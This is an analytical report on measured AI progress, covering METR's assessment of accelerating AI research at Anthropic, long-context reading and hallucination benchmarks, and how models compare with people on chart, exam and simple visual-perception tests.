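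People doubted AI progress a second time after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4 and were disappointed, and some missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI brought it back within days. But GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly on the reasoning trend, which stood at 150.1 that day. Epoch AI fitted the trend later and included GPT-5 in it, so the match shows that GPT-5 was no worse than expected from models released around the same time, not that anyone could have predicted its score.

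The disappointment with GPT-5 probably had more to do with what people compared it with. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. In Epoch AI's older data, GPT-4 scored about 21 points more than InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, though InstructGPT's score is very uncertain. The two gains were therefore roughly similar. But models OpenAI released in between had already made much of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier.

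The record rose another 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, so the predicted slowdown didn't happen on this measure. Some disappointed users may still have been right about their own work, because better competition mathematics was of little use to someone who mostly wanted help with letters.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The latest claim of a speed-up concerns one company, Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with employees.

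METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

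METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

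Epoch AI's scores for released models allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate. Extending the period by 12 days to include Fable 5 raises the rate to 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. Fable 5 therefore accounts for most of the apparent speed-up in the public data.

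thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the newer internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, though someone looking only at public models could argue this. Outsiders can't examine the internal models. They also can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right extensively.

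METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings and said the company had withheld details partly to avoid giving others "a road map" for going faster. That reason is sensible, but without those details readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

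METR named two ways the index could exaggerate the change. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's data give some support to the second point. In September 2025, Anthropic's best released model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Fable 5 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's best. So part of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with a competitor, which the field as a whole can't do.

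The estimate could also be too low. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that automating more research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

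### Whether images have sped up too

None of these findings measures progress on images separately. Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures, but Epoch AI warns that all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. METR's time horizon also measures mainly software work. Epoch AI said in April that it would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few cover a wide enough range of models.

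The ECI is broader, but it still gives each model a single score, which can be higher even if the model is no better at processing images. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which models' actual scores differed from those predicted from their overall ability. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, one Claude model did better than predicted and one Gemini model did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies have different priorities. If so, the highest ECI score can rise quickly when a company that concentrates on code takes the lead, while progress on images continues at its old pace.

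TextVQA can't show whether progress has sped up either, because it is saturated. Scores near the maximum would rise slowly even if models were getting better at reading text in photographs very fast.

A vision-only index could use the same formula with only image benchmarks in the data. Each model would need several scores in the informative middle range, and Epoch AI requires at least four between 10% and 90% for the ECI. The harder problem is that the trend before reasoning models would be short, because GPT-4's image input became broadly available only in September 2023, a year before the first reasoning models. A short early trend also made the WeirdML V2 result hard to interpret.

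There is some reason to expect a speed-up on images, because software can check the answers to many image questions, such as the value of a bar in a chart, and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning there too. Writing out intermediate steps should help when a question requires several facts from one picture. It should help much less when the model has missed a detail, because reasoning about the image tokens can't recover something they don't contain. Progress may therefore have sped up a good deal for questions about charts and diagrams and much less for noticing what is in a picture. A forecaster who applies the ECI's 14 points a year to both is assuming that they improve at the same rate, which can't be tested with the index.

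## Reading and searching very long texts

The claim that AI will surpass people is easiest to defend for long texts. Context windows of a million tokens are now common, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read that much. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to start answering at its highest effort setting. It would take longer with a full window, but even if it took ten times as long, it would start answering in under 40 minutes, nearly 80 times faster than a person could read the text.

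The price difference is just as large. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a standard price of $4 for Google's newest model. Paying a person the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 for fifty hours of work costs $362.50. For a second question about the same text, Google charges 20 cents per million tokens, because it has stored the results of processing the text. A person wouldn't have to read everything again either, but would have forgotten much of it.

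In volume, models have already reached the superhuman reading that Steinhardt predicted for 2030. It is harder to establish how well they use what they read.

### Finding the right passage

Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out repeated words. Many people had assumed that models handled long texts as well as short ones after models soon got near-perfect scores on early tests of long context windows. Those tests hid one sentence in a large amount of unrelated text and asked the model about it.

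MRCR, a test from OpenAI, is harder because it contains decoys. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. In the hardest version, eight of the requests are identical, so the conversation might contain eight different poems about tapirs. At the end, the user asks for a word-for-word copy of one of them, such as the sixth, so the model has to find the poems and keep track of their order. A program measures how closely the copy matches the original, and a partial match earns partial credit.

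The table shows how OpenAI's models did on the eight-request version at different lengths. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are OpenAI's, as reproduced by CodingFleet, and the others are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Length of conversation (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
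| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 could take in a million tokens, but it read texts near that length poorly. About six months later, Astra had almost eliminated the problem on this test.

The size of a context window therefore only limits how much text a model can accept. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models in March that were all advertised as accepting a million tokens, and their scores near that length ranged from 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also notes that GPT-5.2 had looked almost perfect partly because its window ended at 256,000 tokens, so nobody could test it on longer texts. Newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2% in OpenAI's comparison, less than half of Opus 4.6's score, though the two results may come from different test settings.

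MRCR has no human baseline, and a person's score would depend almost entirely on the tools allowed. Someone working from memory after 50 hours of reading would almost certainly fail, but with a search box they could type "tapir", count to the sixth poem and copy it perfectly in a couple of minutes. Astra's score shows that models have largely overcome a weakness of their own, but it doesn't show that they have surpassed a person with a computer.

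Models have a clearer advantage when there is no obvious word to search for. For example, a lawyer may want to find every clause in a lease that moves a cost onto the tenant, when each clause is worded differently. Keyword search is little help, but a model can search by meaning.

### Following a chain of links

Many questions about a long text require several lookups, each depending on the one before. GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, isolates this skill. The model gets a long list of links between points and has to work out, for example, which points it can reach from a given start in a certain number of steps. The points have meaningless names, so the model can't guess from general knowledge.

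Small error rates add up quickly in such a task. If a model gets each lookup right 99% of the time, it will get 20 in a row right about 82% of the time, and 30 in a row about 74% of the time.

On inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%, according to Google results reported by ASCII.jp. Astra was close to perfect on MRCR at similar lengths, so finding a passage is evidently much easier for it than following a chain. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, narrowed this gap within weeks, scoring 96.2% according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

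A person would need days to work through a list of this length by hand and would probably make mistakes. But a short computer program solves GraphWalks exactly, and current models can write that program. The test is useful for measuring how well a model can combine information scattered through a text, which matters for tasks that no program could do.

### Understanding a whole text

Neither test requires the model to understand much, since a patient person could pass both in a language they can't read. Judging whether a novel's narrator is lying, or whether two parts of a long report contradict each other, is a different skill, and researchers have some measurements of how well people do it.

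*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including reports, long conversations and collections of computer code. Guessing at random would earn 25%. Human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question. The best model that answered directly scored 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%.

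That was a narrow win, and with only 503 questions, the choice of questions alone can shift a score by about four points either way. The time limit matters more. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, less than half of the shortest text. The experts had to skim and search, so their score is a fair baseline for an analyst with a deadline, but not for a scholar who has spent a month with a book.

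*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models understand whole novels. People who had read recent novels for pleasure wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model received the whole book and had to judge both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Human readers got about 97% of a sample of pairs right. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8%. Models did much better when a single sentence in the book was enough to judge the claims than when the answer depended on the whole story.

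So people did about as well as the best models when given 15 minutes, and far better when they had read the book. Both studies are old by the standards of this field. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before reasoning models, and current models would very probably do much better on the novels. Even so, GPT-4o's score of 55.8% is a reason not to treat a high MRCR score as proof of understanding. Some models in the same study had done well on artificial search tests but did no better than chance on the novels.

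Tests of understanding also tend to use shorter texts than tests of search. Artificial Analysis has a test called AA-LCR, in which models have to draw conclusions from long documents. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives their length as 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. That is at most a tenth of a current context window, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can understand a text of a million tokens.

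### Reviewing research

Systematic reviews are among the most demanding reading jobs people routinely do. Researchers set rules for which studies count, search for everything published on a medical question, screen thousands of papers and copy out the results of those that qualify. Two people usually do each step independently, because one person misses too much.

Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a system called otto-SR that does this work with language models, and described it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They compared it with pairs of human reviewers:

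| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data copied out correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

For every 100 relevant studies, the system would miss about 3 and the people about 18. For every 1,000 irrelevant studies, the system would wrongly accept 21 and the people 19.

The researchers then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful medical reviews. This took two days, and they estimated that the same work would normally take one person about 12 years. In a typical review, otto-SR found two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. Adding new studies made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those of a third no longer significant.

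This is the best evidence for the claim about reading, because it measures accuracy on real work against people who do that work. The system also used GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, both well behind current models. But the task suits a machine unusually well, because the reviewers write the rules down in advance and the system can judge each paper separately. Although it reads an enormous amount in total, it never has to process a million tokens at once, so it avoids the decline in performance on longer inputs that Chroma found.

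Summarizing takes more judgement, since the writer has to decide what matters and how strongly to put it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a broad one, for example by leaving out which group of patients a treatment had worked in. The odds of such an overstatement were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in people's. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem, and newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones.

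A much more recent model, Mythos 5.2, shows a similar weakness. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem, and treated minor variations on existing work as more novel than they were. Anthropic still judged it highly capable of supporting literature review. In its tests, participants used the model to work on difficult biology problems. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

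An expert in the field may therefore still be better at judging which five papers out of 5,000 deserve attention, even if the model is less likely to overlook any of the 5,000.

### Facts from memory, and hallucination rates

Models also answer questions without being given a text, using what they learned in training. The mistakes they make this way get a lot of attention, and people often misread the best-known statistic about these mistakes.

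The statistic comes from a test by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer, and the questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know it. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no documents or web search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then sorts the answers into four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Two of the measures are:

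- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Correct answers don't appear in the second formula at all. To find the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions it failed to get right:

share answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. Astra therefore hallucinated on 0.37 × 0.51, or about 19%, of all questions. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, so it hallucinated on about 8% of all questions. The table shows the equivalent numbers for 1,000 questions.

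| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |

Excluding partly correct answers, about 23% of the answers Astra gave were wrong, as were about 13% of Argon's. These questions were chosen for their difficulty, and the share would be much lower on everyday questions, which models answer correctly far more often. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly could have a hallucination rate of 51% and still get only about 5% of all questions wrong.

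Whether Astra or Argon is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 1,000 questions, Astra gets 130 more right than Argon and 114 more wrong. It is more useful if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, but less useful once the harm is about 1.15 times the good. Artificial Analysis's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones with equal weight, so the two models score almost the same, with 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. A pharmacist checking a dose would be better off with Argon, though Astra would be more useful in a pub quiz.

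Both are far better than the models of a year earlier. In the original paper, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model which declined all 6,000 questions would have come fourth.

In October, Artificial Analysis dropped test questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new version, compared with 15% on the old one. These rates aren't comparable, because some of the answers marked wrong in September may have been reasonable replies to flawed questions, and the change in difficulty could also have affected the rate.

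On the new questions, Gemini 4 Carbon has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. It is more accurate than Argon, which scores 48%, but it also guesses more, answering about 5% of all questions wrongly compared with 2% for Argon. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a hallucination rate of 50%. The most accurate models are not the ones that guess least. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's October results, at 68%. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked that model's successor, Fable 5.2, first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

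Jackson and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people, so their test doesn't show how a model would do against a panel with one specialist per topic. Such a panel would have the advantage that a tax lawyer who gets a question about arteries knows to pass it to the doctor.

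## Exam questions and charts

Models have also improved at answering questions about images. The clearest record comes from the benchmarks MMMU, which contains university-level questions about pictures, and CharXiv, which contains questions about charts from scientific papers. Models started far below people on both, but the best ones caught up with typical human scores within two years. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model interprets images accurately, because knowledge and reasoning can make up for details it has missed.

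### University questions with pictures

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced 11,550 questions that about 50 students collected from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, or wrote themselves. The questions cover 30 subjects, from music to mechanical engineering, and the images include diagrams, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options. Random guessing scores 22.1% on the 900 validation questions.

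The human baseline comes from 90 final-year university students, three for each subject. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject and could use textbooks, but not the internet. Yue and colleagues call these students experts, and report scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the middle and 88.6% for the best. They appear to have ranked the three students within each subject. If so, 88.6% is the combined score of the best student in each of the 30 subjects, and no single student would come close to it on the whole exam.

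GPT-4 with vision scored 56.8% on the same questions, and GPT-4 without the images scored 34.9%. Soon after, Google's report *Gemini* presented Gemini Ultra's score of about 59% as a notable advance.

Yue and colleagues also had specialists examine 150 of GPT-4's wrong answers. The model had misread the image in 35% of them, lacked the necessary knowledge in 29% and made reasoning errors in 26%. In one computer-science question that it got wrong, it correctly identified the double circles in a diagram of a simple computing machine but lacked the knowledge that a double circle marks a state in which the machine accepts its input.

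Scores then rose quickly. GPT-4o reached 69.1% in May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Enhanced reasoning* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, at 82.0% and the best of the rivals it compares at 82.9%, both about level with the middle students. AI Stats, a website that collects developers' results, lists GPT-5 at 84.2%, GPT-5.1 at 85.4% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from April 2026, at 86%, which is still below the best students. Much stronger models have come out since April, so the record is probably higher now.

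### Taking away the shortcuts

One MMMU question shows a virus infecting a bacterium in five stages, labelled A to E, and asks for the name of each stage. To answer it properly, a student has to see what is happening at each letter and know what the stages are called. But the first option lists the stages in the order they occur, from attachment to the bursting of the cell, and illustrators normally letter such drawings in that order. Llama 3, a text-only model from Meta, replied that it couldn't see the image but still chose the right option.

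To deal with such shortcuts, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, made the test harder in three steps:

1. They removed questions that models could answer without the image. Four text-only models tried each question ten times, and the researchers dropped it if at least three of the four were right more than five times.
2. They increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o suggested new wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people checked them in two rounds. Reviewers also threw out 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
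3. They put the question inside the picture. Annotators took photos and screenshots of each question on a screen, with different backgrounds and fonts, so the model received no separate text.

GPT-4o's score fell at every step:

| Version of the test | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original MMMU (validation questions) | 69.1% |
| Filtered questions, four options | 64.7% |
| Filtered questions, up to ten options | 54.0% |
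| Up to ten options, question inside the picture | 49.7% |

Filtering cost GPT-4o only 4.4 points, so questions that text-only models could answer had raised its score somewhat, but not by much. The extra options cost it 10.7 points, and a simple model of guessing explains about half of that. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest. Blind guessing earns 24.9% on the version with four options, so:

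k + (1 − k) × 0.249 = 0.647, which gives k = 0.53

Blind guessing scores 12.8% on the version with more options, rather than 10%, because some questions have fewer than ten options. With the same k, the predicted score is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128, or 59%. GPT-4o scored 54%. The five-point shortfall probably came from questions on which it could rule out three wrong answers but not nine.

GPT-4o copied out the questions in the pictures with about 92% accuracy, and telling it to write out the text before answering barely changed its score. Reading the words was therefore not the main difficulty in the last step.

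GPT-4o's official MMMU-Pro score, the average of the last two versions, is 51.9%. Just over a year later, newer models had made up for the drop in scores. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 81.0% for that model, 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 68.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Smaller models have improved too. Google DeepMind reports 76.9% for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model from 2026, compared with 49.7% for a slightly smaller version of its predecessor.

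Nobody has measured the human baseline for MMMU-Pro directly. Yue and colleagues estimated it from the original students' answers to 577 of the questions. They assumed that a student who had written out a solution would give the same answer with ten options, and they treated all other answers as guesses. They also assumed that people would do just as well with the question inside the picture. Their estimates were 73.0% for the worst students, 80.8% for the middle group and 85.4% for the best.

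With 577 questions, chance alone can shift such a figure by about three points either way. The extra options might also have misled some students who had worked out a solution, in which case the true human scores would be lower. The best models of late 2025 were probably about level with the middle students, though they could easily have been a few points ahead or behind.

### Charts from scientific papers

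Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) created CharXiv because they thought older chart benchmarks made models look better than they were. Several open models had trained on questions very similar to those in the tests. When the researchers wrote new questions about the same charts, the score of one such model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%. The leading commercial models did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones.

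CharXiv has 2,323 charts, which graduate students picked from papers in eight subjects. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions, on things like axis labels, and one reasoning question. The reasoning questions need no specialist knowledge beyond what is in the chart, so they test seeing more directly than MMMU does. Most of them are not multiple choice, which leaves little room for guessing. GPT-4o scored only 10.8% when it answered without the charts.

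One reasoning question shows a box plot, in which a box spans the middle half of the data, and asks for the interquartile range to the nearest 0.02. Working it out takes three steps:

1. Knowledge: the interquartile range is the width of the box.
2. Seeing: the solver has to read the positions of the box's two edges against the axis.
3. Reasoning: the solver subtracts one from the other and rounds the result.

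The correct answer is 0.14. GPT-4o measured the right thing but put the edges at −0.05 and 0.10, which gave a width of 0.15. That is halfway between 0.14 and 0.16, and it rounded up to 0.16. A slightly more precise reading would have given the right answer. Claude 3 Sonnet also subtracted correctly, but it treated the data as symmetrical, wrongly put the edges at −0.10 and 0.10, and answered 0.20.

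On the reasoning questions in the validation set, people scored 80.5%, GPT-4o scored 47.1%, and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 with vision scored 37.1%. The gap between people and GPT-4o was widest when the answer was a number that might not be printed on the chart, as with the box plot. On those questions, people scored 83.4% and GPT-4o scored 34.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on the reasoning questions in November 2025, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still just under 70%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the human baseline was 0.9 points, or nine of the 1,000 validation questions. The choice of questions alone can shift a score of around 80% by about 2.5 points either way, so Gemini 3 Pro had caught up with the people in the study, but there is no good evidence that it had overtaken them. Google's claim in *Gemini 3 Pro* that the model "notably outperforms the human baseline" is therefore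 too strong.

Wang and colleagues describe the people they tested as in-house participants, presumably colleagues or students who were used to reading scientific charts. They got the same instructions as the models, and the same automatic grader marked their answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that grading errors and human slips explain why the participants scored only 80.5% on questions that need no specialist knowledge. If so, a careful person with enough time could score higher.

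An older benchmark shows how much the choice of people can affect a comparison. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,141 mathematical questions about images, including geometry diagrams, charts and puzzles. Its human baseline of 60.3% came from online workers with at least a high-school diploma, who had 20 minutes to answer five questions. GPT-4 with vision scored 49.9% overall but already beat these workers on algebra and on questions about tables and graphs of functions. In May 2024, OpenAI reported 63.8% for GPT-4o. The model was therefore above the human baseline on MathVista but more than 30 points below the human baseline on CharXiv. MathVista's baseline was probably easier to beat because four minutes per question is not much for a geometry problem.

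### Whether models see as well as experts

The "experts" in MMMU are students. MMMU-Pro estimates that the three students tested on clinical medicine scored 50%, 61% and 83%, on only 18 questions. A model that matches them is at the level of a good undergraduate and may still be well behind a doctor who reads scans every day.

Contamination could also have raised the models' scores, because many MMMU questions came from textbooks and websites that may have been in the training data. Yue and colleagues did tell the students to avoid questions with answers right next to them. MMMU-Pro reuses MMMU questions, so a model that had memorized an answer could still pick it out of ten options.

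CharXiv can be used to check whether a model saw the answers in training, because the answers to its validation questions are public and those to its test questions are private. GPT-4o scored 47.1% on the validation questions and 47.0% on the test questions, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. A newer model that did much better on the validation questions would probably have seen some of the answers.

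Text-only shortcuts may matter more now than they did in 2024. Yue and colleagues filtered the questions using models that had far less knowledge than current ones, which could probably answer more of the remaining questions without the images. Developers could test this by running each new model with and without the images and reporting both scores.

Still, shortcuts and guessing can't explain most of the progress. GPT-4o scored 17 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, but later models reached about 81% on MMMU-Pro, the harder test. With ten options per question, blind guessing adds less than three points to a score that high. Guessing helps even less on CharXiv, where the best score rose by 34 points in 17 months. Models that depended mainly on shortcuts should have stayed well below people on both tests. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the best models answer such questions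 about as well as good students do.

This doesn't show that they see equally well, because better knowledge and reasoning alone can raise a score a lot. GPT-4 with vision got 43.2% of MMMU's validation questions wrong. If misread images caused 35% of those errors, as in the sample Yue and colleagues examined, they led to wrong answers on about 15% of all the questions. A model that misread images just as often but made no other mistakes would score about 85%, almost as high as the 86% that AI Stats lists for Qwen 3.6 Plus. That score is a best case, since a model that corrects one mistake on a question may then make another.

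MMMU-Pro provides direct evidence of the same effect. On the version with extra options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when it answered immediately and 55.0% on the same pictures when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but only 1.6 in art and design.

The CharXiv results are stronger evidence that models have become better at seeing, because the questions require little outside knowledge. To go from 47% to 81%, a model must read lines, bars and axes more accurately, or at least check its first reading more carefully. But the questions specify what to look for, while a radiologist often has to notice something on a scan that nobody has asked about.

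## Visual tasks that are easy for people

Knowledge and reasoning can make up for weak visual perception when a model answers questions about a chart or an exam diagram. In 2026, several research groups tried to rule this out with tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or counting the blocks in a stack. These tasks are the least favourable to the claim that AI surpasses people. On four of the resulting benchmarks, people scored between 93% and 95%, and the best models scored between 50% and 69%.

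### Puzzles made for children

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They searched the web for similar pictures and discarded any that relied on text or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question and an answer for each picture and explained why the answer was right, and two experts had to agree with them. This left 388 questions of 22 types. About two thirds are not multiple choice, so guessing adds little to a score.

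Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as good students on MMMU-Pro and CharXiv.

| Type of task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing lines through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
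| Imagining folded paper | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Matching the two ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Each type has only 18 questions on average, so one answer can shift a score by five or six percentage points. Even so, most of the gaps between models and people are far too large to be due to chance. Models did best on questions where a rule describes the answer, such as the logical patterns, and very badly at counting blocks, where some are hidden behind others.

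In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described following the cup's line down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but it had switched to a different line at a crossing. The cup's line led to the blue bin and the apple core's to the green one, but Gemini swapped the two.

Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version to 80 children from one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children had one 45-minute class period. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the three-year-olds averaged about 40%, the six-year-olds about 65% and the twelve-year-olds about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%, and most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

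With 20 questions, each answer is worth five percentage points, so Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds is only one question. A three-year-old may also get a question wrong because they misunderstood it or lost interest after half an hour. The three-year-olds' average of 40% doesn't fit the paper's description of these as tasks that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly. The adults' score on the full set is a much more reliable baseline.

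*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar gap with slightly older models. Its 500 multiple-choice questions cover ten types of task, including reading clocks, fitting jigsaw pieces and finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid. GPT-5 scored 67.3%, while children aged six and seven averaged 95.3%, though only three were tested. GPT-5 did best on visual memory tasks, at 82%, and worst on tracking tasks, at 48%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 15 months before GPT-5, scored 40.1% overall, so models were improving quickly at these tasks too.

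### When the picture contradicts expectations

Optical illusions and odd pictures can show whether a model's answers reflect the image itself or what similar images usually show. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,004 multiple-choice questions about such pictures. People scored 93.3%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2%, and random guessing would score 29.1%.

That average combines two very different results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97.2% on geometric and spatial illusions, close to people's 98.8%. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.1% on these without seeing the pictures, presumably because its training text described such illusions and their usual answers. It also scored 88.0% on motion illusions without the pictures, since the right answer is usually that the picture is still.

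When a picture shows an anomaly, such as a hand with six fingers, the usual answer is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44% on these pictures, compared with 87% for people. OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model scored at most 2.3%, well below the 28% expected from guessing. It did no better with the pictures than GPT-4 Turbo did without them (2.9%).

A model can only score that far below chance if something steers it away from the right answers. Hou and colleagues designed the wrong options to include answers a model would be likely to give, such as five fingers, which probably explains much of the result. Every question also had a "Not Sure" option that was never correct, so some of the wrong answers may have been cautious.

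### Questions that people have already answered

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried a different way of making sure that a test is easy for people. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published in November, kept only questions that people had already answered correctly. Each question had to pass five gates:

1. **Question clarity.** Annotators rewrote questions until different readers understood them in the same way, for example about whether to count partly hidden objects.
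2. **Answer uniqueness.** There had to be exactly one correct answer.
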